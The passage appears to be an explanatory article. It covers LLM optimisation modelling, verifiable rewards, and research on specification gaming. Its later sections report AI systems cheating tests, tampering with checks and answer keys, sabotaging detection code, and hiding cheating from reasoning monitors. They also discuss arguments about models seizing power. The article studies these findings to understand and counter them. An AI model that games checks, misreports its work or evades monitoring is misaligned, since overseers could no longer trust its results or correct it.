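m.addConstr(3*t + c <= 40)
m.setObjective(60*t + 25*c, GRB.MAXIMIZE)
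m.optimize()
```

The term "ub" sets an upper bound. By default, variables in Gurobi can't be negative, so that condition doesn't need a separate line.

The solver returns 10 tables and 10 chairs, which earn $850. An hour spent on chairs earns $25, compared with $20 for tables, so the workshop makes all the chairs it can sell and uses the other 30 hours for tables. Finally, the model or the user can check the result by putting the numbers back into the formulation. The plan uses 30 + 10 = 40 hours and earns $600 + $250 = $850. This check can find a mistake in the code, but it can't show whether the formulation describes the workshop correctly.

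### One word, two optima

"Demand for chairs is 10 a week" may mean instead that a customer has ordered 10 chairs, which the workshop must deliver, and that it can sell as many more as it makes. The constraint then points the other way:

| Meaning of "demand" | Constraint | Optimum | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a limit on sales | c ≤ 10 | 10 tables, 10 chairs | $850 |
| an order to fill | c ≥ 10 | 0 tables, 40 chairs | $1,000 |

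Both formulations are valid readings of the description. If the first is correct but the model chooses the second, the workshop makes 40 chairs, sells 10 and earns $250. The opposite mistake costs it $150. The solver reports success either way, and only the owner knows which reading is right.

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, define when a description is complete. Let B(P) be all the plausible ways to fill the gaps in a description P, and let φ(P, b) be the structure of the formulation that results from filling them in way b. The description is complete if:

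**the set of all φ(P, b), for b in B(P), has exactly one member**

The workshop's description fails this test because it leads to at least two formulations. Ge and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a courier's route without saying whether the courier must return to the starting point. They found that even strong language models often declare a problem ready to formulate when such facts are missing, or fill the gap with an unstated assumption.

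Some of the problems researchers use for testing are incomplete too. *OptiMind* (2025) describes one about where to build facilities, in which the goal is to minimise cost and maximise coverage, with no figure for how much coverage is worth. Other problems leave out some of the costs. OpenAI's o-series models invented reasonable values for these, which let the calculation continue but would have hidden the gap from a real user.

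### From labelling words to learning from a solver

The NL4Opt competition of 2022 split the task into two steps. A system first labelled the important parts of a description, then generated a formulation from the labelled text (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, 2025). In the workshop problem, it might label "tables" and "chairs" as variables and "40 hours" as a limit. Early systems used small language models such as BERT and BART. To grade a formulation, the organisers converted it to a standard form and compared its coefficients with those of a correct version (*A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, 2025).

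Larger models could formulate simple problems in a single step but were unreliable on complex ones, so researchers built pipelines that divide the work. Li and colleagues describe one called OptiMUS, which first turns the problem description into a structured record of the parameters, objective, constraints and background. A language model acting as manager then calls on other models to write the mathematics, write the code, and run and evaluate it, repeating steps as needed to correct errors. Another pipeline, Chain-of-Experts, has 11 kinds of specialist and passes a faulty result back along the chain for correction.

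ORLM instead trained language models for this task. It used GPT-4 to expand a small set of examples into many more, each with a description, a formulation and working code. It then varied the objectives and constraints and reworded the descriptions. After training on these examples, open models with about 7 billion parameters did better in the paper's tests than GPT-4 did in a single step.

An example teaches a model to imitate one formulation, although a problem may have several correct ones. SIRL, a system from 2025, therefore uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on what happens when a solver runs the model's code. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, trained a system called SAGE in a similar way, with these rewards:

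| Result of running the code | Reward |
|---|---|
| The code fails | 0 |
| The solver finds the problem infeasible | 0.2 |
| The solver returns a wrong answer | 0.4 |
| The answer matches the known one | 1.0 |

A response from SAGE can receive up to 1 more point for correct layout and, if the answer is right, up to 1 more for a formulation the solver can handle efficiently. In this training, a better response is mostly one that is closer to an answer key, so the people who prepared the key decide what counts as correct.

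Zhao and colleagues compared the systems on eight collections of test problems. The table gives the percentage solved on the first attempt for three of the collections, and the average for all eight:

| System | NL4Opt | IndustryOR | OptMATH | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptiMUS | 76.2 | 45.2 | 20.2 | 61.2 |
| ORLM | 73.8 | 42.9 | 2.6 | 57.2 |
| SIRL | 94.8 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model | 87.8 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 71.8 |
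| SAGE | 94.3 | 69.0 | 45.8 | 80.3 |

The scores for OptiMUS and ORLM come from earlier papers, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. SIRL did very well on NL4Opt, which consists mainly of textbook problems, but on the two harder collections it did worse than DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with no special training in optimisation.

### Larger problems and extra constraints

*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models perform as problems grow. A program generates ten kinds of problem at any size and computes the correct answers. A language model then rewrites each problem as a realistic story, and a further check confirms that the story keeps the original numbers and constraints.

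They compared three ways of answering. The model could reason in words alone, reason with the help of short Python calculations, or write a formulation for a solver. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 on two kinds of problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities and sending goods through a network at the lowest cost:

| Problem | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
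|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour | words alone | 58.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Shortest tour | words and Python | 85.0 | 70.0 | 44.0 |
| Shortest tour | solver | 91.7 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| Network | words alone | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Network | words and Python | 90.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| Network | solver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When the model reasoned in words about a tour of only a few cities, it mostly listed every possible order. With more cities this became impractical, and it switched to rules of thumb such as always going to the nearest unvisited city. These often give a reasonable tour but rarely the shortest. With a solver, the model only has to state the problem correctly, and the solver does the search.

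Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the problem at a time. Using more difficult language to describe the problem or adding a constant to the objective made little difference. Adding a constant is a weak test, though, because it doesn't change which option is best. This result doesn't show that models can work out the right objective from what a user wants.

Adding simple constraints lowered accuracy for every kind of problem they reported. In one example, a person is choosing items to put in a backpack, and taking item 3 reduces the weight the backpack can hold by 2 kilograms. If xᵢ is 1 when the person takes item i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the item's weight and C is the usual capacity, the new constraint is:

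**w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ C − 2x₃**

A problem with unusual conditions is hardly more difficult for a solver than the usual version, but models sometimes left those conditions out. Chen and colleagues suggest that models rely on familiar textbook problems, which seldom include the unusual conditions that real problems often have.

### Variables, objective or constraints?

In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) gave four problems to GPT-5 and two much smaller models, using six different prompts, which produced 72 formulations. They compared the variables, objective and constraints of each formulation separately with those of a reference formulation.

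All 24 of GPT-5's formulations led to the correct optimal value, and its objectives matched the reference. But six of the 24 were incomplete. Five lacked at least one constraint and five lacked at least one variable, with four lacking both. Five of those six were for the hardest problem, scheduling aircraft landings with safe gaps between them. The smaller models made more errors of every kind, including in their objective values.

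Refai and Ahmed conclude that getting the constraints right matters most. They cite a correlation of 0.92 between the size of the errors in a formulation's constraints and the error in its optimal value. That correlation may depend on a single formulation by one of the smaller models, whose answer was off by 160 times the correct value. No other recorded answer was off by more than the correct value itself. For GPT-5, missing variables were as common as missing constraints. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that constraints are the main difficulty, since they added constraints while keeping the problem size the same.

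Comparing parts with a reference can also count harmless differences as errors. For example, one of the smaller models got a lower score on the backpack problem because it added the condition that quantities can't be negative, which was already implied.

Language models find errors harder to correct when the code still runs. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) asked a model to review its own work up to three times. The model corrected 66.7% of the errors that stopped the code from running or made the problem infeasible, but only 21.4% of those where the code ran and solved the wrong problem. The second type was also more common. When code fails, the model gets an error message to work from, but a solver can't detect that a constraint written as "at least" should have been "at most".

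Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model to recognise such errors. They collected programs that gave right and wrong answers, and created additional faulty ones by inserting mistakes into good programs. The reward model learned to score the good programs higher, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as the reward models for chatbots. When a program scores too low, their system searches for a better one, and can revise the general approach as well as individual equations.

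The reported improvement over the best earlier methods averages 7.6 percentage points on three difficult collections of problems, if a problem counts as solved when any of several attempts is right. If the reward model has to choose one attempt, as it would for a real user, the average improvement is 3.7 points.

### Why the right value doesn't prove the formulation right

Most of these tests count a formulation as correct if its optimal value matches the known one. The workshop shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the correct constraint is "at most 10 chairs". A model that writes "exactly 10 chairs" also gets $850, and so does one that forgets to require whole numbers. If a chair earned only $15, the three formulations would give different results:

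| Formulation | Chair earns $25 | Chair earns $15 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 chairs, whole numbers | $850 | $795 |
| Exactly 10 chairs, whole numbers | $850 | $750 |
| At most 10 chairs, fractions allowed | $850 | $800 |

At the original price, making 10 chairs is the best plan anyway, so the difference between "at most" and "exactly" has no effect. *OptArgus* (2026) lists other errors that can stay hidden, such as omitting a cost that is zero in the test data. A company that reuses the formulation with next month's prices may get a bad plan from code that passed its test.

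A correct formulation can also fail. *SOVER* (2026) points out that equivalent formulations may have different optimal values because their objectives use different scales. If the workshop counts its earnings in cents, the optimum is 85,000, which doesn't match 850.

One improvement is to solve both formulations with several sets of data, because two formulations can agree on one set and disagree on another, as *ORGEval* (2025) notes. *ORGEval* instead represents each formulation as a graph, a network of points and links, and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. *ModelEquivBench* (2026) reports on seven aspects of a comparison rather than a single verdict, including whether two formulations allow the same options, rank them in the same order, and have the same optimal value and the same optimal options. For example, at $25 a chair, "at most 10" and "exactly 10" have the same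 optimal value and the same optimal option, but "at most 10" also allows fewer chairs.

All these comparisons require a formulation already known to be correct. The workshop's owner asked a language model because they didn't have one. The owner can still notice that the model's formulation treats 10 chairs as a limit, if the model explains it in words.

### Asking before formulating

A model can also ask about missing facts before it writes the optimisation problem. Ge and colleagues built 100 incomplete problems by removing 178 facts from complete ones. The model can question a simulated user, who knows the missing facts but reveals only what the model asks about. It gets credit for asking about a specific missing fact, such as whether a courier must return, but not for a vague request for more information.

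The paper's own method, InterOPT, keeps a list of unresolved gaps and uses it to decide what to ask next and when to stop. It recovered all the missing facts much more often than other methods when the questions were multiple-choice, but did only about as well as the strongest of them when the questions were open-ended.

A real user may not know the answer yet, and may discover that they dislike a plan only when they see it. Drossman and colleagues studied this difficulty using a problem from San Francisco, where the school district was changing its start times. An earlier attempt to optimise start times in Boston had failed because people felt excluded. In San Francisco, researchers had given principals, parents and officials interactive spreadsheets to explore the options themselves.

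Drossman and colleagues replaced the spreadsheets with a language model and simplified the problem to ten schools and three start times, which allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. They also replaced the people with language models playing principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators. Each simulated person had a hidden utility function:

**U = w₁ × start time + w₂ × load + w₃ × stability**

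The weights add up to 1. The first term scores the start time of one particular school as 0, 0.5 or 1. The load term is 1 if no start time has more than a certain number of students, and 0 otherwise. This cap limits the number of buses needed. The stability term is 1 if the average change from current start times stays within a limit.

Suppose a principal gives a weight of 0.5 to a late start, 0.2 to meeting the limit on load and 0.3 to avoiding too many changes in start times. A schedule that starts the school at 8:40, meets the limit on load and changes too many start times has a utility of 0.25 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.45. Moving the school to 9:30 with no other effect would raise the utility to 0.7. The principal doesn't reveal these numbers, and may tell the model only that mornings are hard for families.

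There were 436 simulated people, with different utility functions, ways of speaking and kinds of feedback. The study measured how often the model found a schedule with the highest possible utility for the person it was talking to, and the average utility as a share of that maximum:

| Procedure | Best schedule found | Average share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting schedule, no changes | 8.3% | 0.56 |
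| One message and one reply | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| One message that tries to include everything relevant | 26.3% | 0.75 |
| Conversation | 65.1% | 0.93 |

Conversation helped a great deal, even compared with a single message that included all the information. But unlike real people, the simulated people had a tool that told them whether a proposed schedule was the best possible for them, and some could also see which of their goals it missed. Among those who spoke vaguely, the success rate was 69.7% with the more detailed tool and 44.0% with the yes-or-no version. Real people may also change their minds, while the simulated people's utility functions stayed fixed.

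### Fewer ways to break the problem

Drossman and colleagues also compared four designs for the model that did the optimising. A general chatbot that wrote its own code found the best schedule for 31.4% of the simulated people. Giving it a description of the problem and a basic formulation, and running the solver for it, raised this to 50.2%. Presenting the solver's output as a readable timetable raised it to 54.8%.

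The best design, at 65.1%, could only fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight of an objective, limit an objective, or remove a constraint it had added. Not letting it write code prevented a kind of error that users couldn't detect. In one conversation, a model that wrote its own code suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the model removed the requirement that one of the schools have a start time.

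These experiments used GPT-4.1. With GPT-5, the general chatbot's success rate rose to 44.7% and the restricted design's was 63.3%, so the better model narrowed the gap. The restricted design can also directly handle only the kinds of request its designers chose in advance. For example, a parent who wants two schools to start at different times would have to choose the times, because none of the four operations can express the condition that they differ.

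Each conversation was meant to satisfy one person. A schedule that is perfect for one principal may be bad for parents at another school, and the study doesn't cover how to choose between their preferences. The model can help people express what they want, but the district still has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

### Reward code and new features

Language models also write rewards for robots. In 2023 researchers at NVIDIA and several universities introduced Eureka, which gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of a simulated environment. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as code, and the system trained a policy on each. It measured how well each policy did the task and returned the results to GPT-4, which wrote improved rewards. The researchers reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. A follow-up in 2024,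 DrEureka, used a similar method to prepare policies for real robots, including a robot dog that balanced on a yoga ball.

Like shaping bonuses, Eureka's rewards serve a separate goal. The researchers still wrote the measure they used to choose the best reward. For a running humanoid, faster running scored higher on that measure. When a person instead described in words how the running should look, the robot ran more slowly, but most people in a small survey preferred the result.

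For prediction, language models can suggest features that a search through existing columns would miss. CAAFE, introduced by Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and Frank Hutter in 2023, gives a language model a description of a dataset and asks it to write code for new columns. For example, it might calculate body mass index from height and weight. The system keeps a new feature only if it improves predictions on held-back data, the same test a wrapper uses. CAAFE improved results on 11 of 14 datasets.

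The person who chooses the target variable still decides what counts as a better prediction. If a hospital chooses medical spending as the target, for example, new features won't make spending a better measure of medical need.

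## From 2024: rewards that a program can check

In SAGE's training, a solver checked the model's answers, so nobody had to rate them. Since 2024, developers have used similar checks to train general-purpose language models on a much larger scale. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with an answer key, run code against tests, or verify a proof line by line. Developers call the results verifiable rewards.

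One reason for the change was that language models can exploit reward models by finding answers that the reward models overrate. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave this reason for training a model called R1-Zero without a reward model. R1-Zero earned reward only for a correct result and for using the required format. During training, its success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Such systems are called reasoning models because they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

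The strictest checks are those for formal proofs. Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system trained using Lean to check its proofs, had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People had first translated the problems into Lean. Lean can't check whether a translation is accurate, so it would still accept a valid proof of a mistranslated problem.

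### Learning from a group of attempts

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r. The method then calculates how far each attempt is above or below the rest of its group:

**advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

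Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, a group of eight attempts gives these advantages:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all the attempts at a problem pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems that it solves only some of the time. Training reinforces a single pass among seven failures most strongly, which helps the model learn from a rare success on a hard problem. But if that pass exploited a flaw in the check, training reinforces the exploit just as strongly. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so when a response contains a sound argument, a lucky guess and the right answer, training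 reinforces all three.

### Three programs and a leap year

A small example shows how code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the number of days in February. The tests expect 29 for the year 2000, 28 for 2023 and 29 for 2024. Here are three possible programs:

```
# A: the full calendar rule
29 if year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0) else 28

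# B: every fourth year
29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

# C: only the leap years in the tests
29 if year in (2000, 2024) else 28
```

All three pass every test and earn the full reward. For the years 2001 to 2100, A is right for all 100, B for 99 and C for 77. B is wrong only for 2100, which is divisible by 100 but not by 400.

Adding a test can make the selection worse. Suppose the developer adds a test for 1900, when February had 28 days. B fails and C still passes, so the new test removes the better of the two faulty programs. A test for 2028 would catch C, but a model that can see the tests could add 2028 to C's list.

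Suppose the developer forgets the rule about centuries and writes a test that expects 29 for the year 2100. Only B passes, and the correct program fails. The test score is hackable as Skalse and colleagues defined the term, because a program can score higher while becoming less accurate.

### How reasoning models respond to flawed tasks

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models programming problems with one wrong test, along with several other tasks in which an unwanted action would score well:

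| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Data entry | inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Sales | reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Customer service | withholding a feedback link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
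| Multiple choice, known score | choosing a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Multiple choice, harmful action | choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

For customer service, the gaming rate is how often a model withholds the link from hostile customers minus how often it withholds it from friendly ones. If a model withheld the link from 60% of hostile customers and 20% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be 40%. A model that omitted the link equally often with both groups would have a gaming rate of zero. The email setting uses a similar comparison, with an email that recommends a replacement for a different product.

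Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing. It read the checking program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary. These models all date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

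The researchers tested whether reinforcement learning increases gaming by comparing four pairs of open models, each made up of a version from before this training and one from after. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise could mean going from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the others, possibly because the training had included many programming tasks.

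Some of the increase reflects greater ability. The earlier versions struggled in the more complicated settings, and a model has to be able to work through a data-entry task to game it. The study also couldn't establish whether the models had learned particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but the error ranges overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with reasoning off as at any other setting.

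Some of the settings show a fault more clearly than others. A model told to write code that passes the tests may satisfy a wrong test because it is following instructions. Withholding a feedback link from an angry customer is harder to defend, since the model was instructed to share the link with everyone.

### Tampering with the check

A good specification can still fail if the program that checks it has a weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, many of them from the researchers involved.

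One example comes from *NetHack*, a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels, and a program checked for success. An agent passed the program's check in 40% of its attempts, far more often than earlier systems. Researchers who watched it play found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould and ate it, which makes the player hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program counted this as reaching the Oracle.

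Earlier agents in the same game had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored better, with the help of a reward model based on a language model's judgement of progress. A check that has worked for years may fail when a stronger system trains against it.

The other case involves FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the language model then tries to improve the best ones. On one task, the evaluator compared a program's output with a stored correct answer. One program found this answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Other programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code was written for ordinary ones.

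FunSearch's best-known mathematical results are safer from this kind of tampering because anyone can check them without trusting the program that found them. They are large sets of points on a grid with no three in a line.

### One model, three results

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

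METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

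Some made-up numbers show why the choice matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails three. Suppose also that its success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, and that cheating is equally common at every length. The table compares this example with METR's estimates:

| Cheating attempts count as | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
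|---|---|---|---|---|
| failures | 3 of 10 | 4 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| missing data | 3 of 6 | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | 7 of 10 | 64 hours | over 270 hours | – |

The rows apply different definitions of success to the same model behaviour, and the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as intended, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating and didn't try. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes several of the long tasks that provide the most information, which is why that estimate's interval is so wide.

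METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond others at software and research tasks. It also thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published account, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

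### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The AI researcher Alex Turner had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward, though behavior like this can seem to support it.

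His argument starts from the fact that, in the group method above, the reward determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt, whether or not the model thinks about the reward or even knows that it exists. Training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the rewarded attempt. Programs A and C both earned a reward of 1, but a model that wrote A becomes more likely to work out the calendar rule, while one that wrote C becomes more likely to copy answers from the tests.

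Turner compared reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without becoming part of it. A model also can't be reinforced for something it never tries. Jueng's agents, for example, rarely got far enough to learn about the goal. Similarly, a model that has never interfered with its reward has not learned to do so, even if interfering would earn the highest possible reward.

The argument is strongest for methods that adjust a policy directly. A Q-learning agent, by contrast, chooses actions by their estimated future reward, so reward plays a part in its decisions. FunSearch differs from both because its selection process keeps high-scoring programs whether or not the language model that writes them has any goal.

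Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, defended the opposing view in 2022. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that a model that understands its own situation may learn to "play the training game". It would behave well during training to gain people's trust, and later seize power to control its own rewards. She expects this because raters and tests make mistakes. When a mistake rewards the wrong behaviour, a model that aims for the score does better than one that aims to do what people intended, so training favours the first.

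This reasoning holds only if the model tries score-seeking and connects what it learns across many tasks. Turner's argument allows for this. If thinking about how its work will be graded helps a model pass, training will reinforce that thinking. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which kinds of reasoning appear during training and how widely they spread.

Even if every test in training is correct, a model may learn to pass tests rather than to write correct code. Either goal would earn the model the same rewards, so developers will see a difference only when a test is wrong. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a model learns an unintended goal that fits the training rewards but leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because it can happen even when the reward has no fault.

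### What a model learns from cheating

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested how far such lessons spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers further trained a language model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Claude's training, choosing tasks they knew a model could exploit.

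The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with fictional attackers and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training based on human ratings made the model behave well in conversations, but problems remained on longer tasks with tools.

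The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. They attribute this to an association between cheating and other kinds of wrongdoing in the text a language model learns from. On this explanation, a model that learns to cheat against people's wishes also picks up some of the other wrongdoing, and permission to cheat weakens the association.

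This result supports Turner's claim that the reward doesn't determine what a model learns. The model earned rewards for the same kind of cheating in both cases, but what it learned depended on one instruction. The result is less reassuring about safety, because the behaviour that spread was worse than the cheating that training rewarded. It also doesn't rule out Cotra's view, since sabotaging a cheating detector would help a reward-seeking model keep collecting reward.

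The researchers made cheating easy to learn by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to the same result.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control over AI, including reward hacking. They asked whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk.

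Their rating depends on two studies. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward in less than 1% of trials, although nobody had trained them to do this. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues found that some reasoning models asked to beat a chess program tampered with the game instead. Both studies used artificial conditions, and the review found it unclear how readily such behaviour would appear without them.

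The review was published in 2026, but its search for studies ended in August 2025, so its rating doesn't cover Anthropic's experiment or the work of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. These add real training tasks and a wider range of settings, though in both cases the researchers deliberately provided opportunities to cheat. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol has less of this limitation, because METR was trying to measure the model's ability and the cheating interfered with the measurement. Together they make it hard to doubt that current models exploit scores without being asked to. There is much weaker evidence that training on flawed rewards produces a lasting desire for reward or power.

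### Remedies and their effects

The simplest remedy is to give the model an honest alternative. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip an impossible task or give up on a problem they couldn't solve. In the data-entry setting, this reduced gaming to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. It worked less well in the programming settings. Averaged over all three settings with an impossible task, gaming fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed level or rose slightly for the others.

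Telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely gamed the tasks. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed less in programming. A developer who could name the exact exploit, as these instructions did, could often fix the check instead.

Dharna and colleagues describe two repairs of that sort. In one project, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle needed. The first model began adding comments that described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second labelled them accordingly. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code. In the other project, an agent learned to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine.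 The researchers took those coils out of the agent's control and retrained it, and it succeeded without them. Like Dantzig when he removed vinegar, they changed the decision variables but not the objective.

A developer who can't find every flaw in advance can look for cheating afterwards. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes a small neural network that reads a record of an agent's work, including its written reasoning, and estimates whether the agent cheated. In a test on 690 records, it caught 83% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest work. A large language model used as a judge caught 71% at the same false-alarm rate and, by a rough estimate, cost 10,000 times as much per record.

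When cheating is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate makes most flags wrong. If 100 of 10,000 records involve cheating, the detector catches 83 of them but also flags 495 honest ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. The test records were also unusual because the agents that cheated had been told to cheat, and the researchers later removed those instructions from the text.

The detector depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When it can read that reasoning, it scores a random cheating record higher than a random honest one about 95% of the time. Without the reasoning, that figure falls to 62%, where guessing would give 50%, and the detector catches only 9% of the cheating. A version trained on actions alone does better, ranking the two records correctly 76% of the time and catching 23% of the cheating.

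In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. With enough training, the model went on cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning, because the penalty had made the written reasoning another target. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training against its models' reasoning. It also warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to hide it, and that outside testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether the models were misbehaving less or hiding it better.
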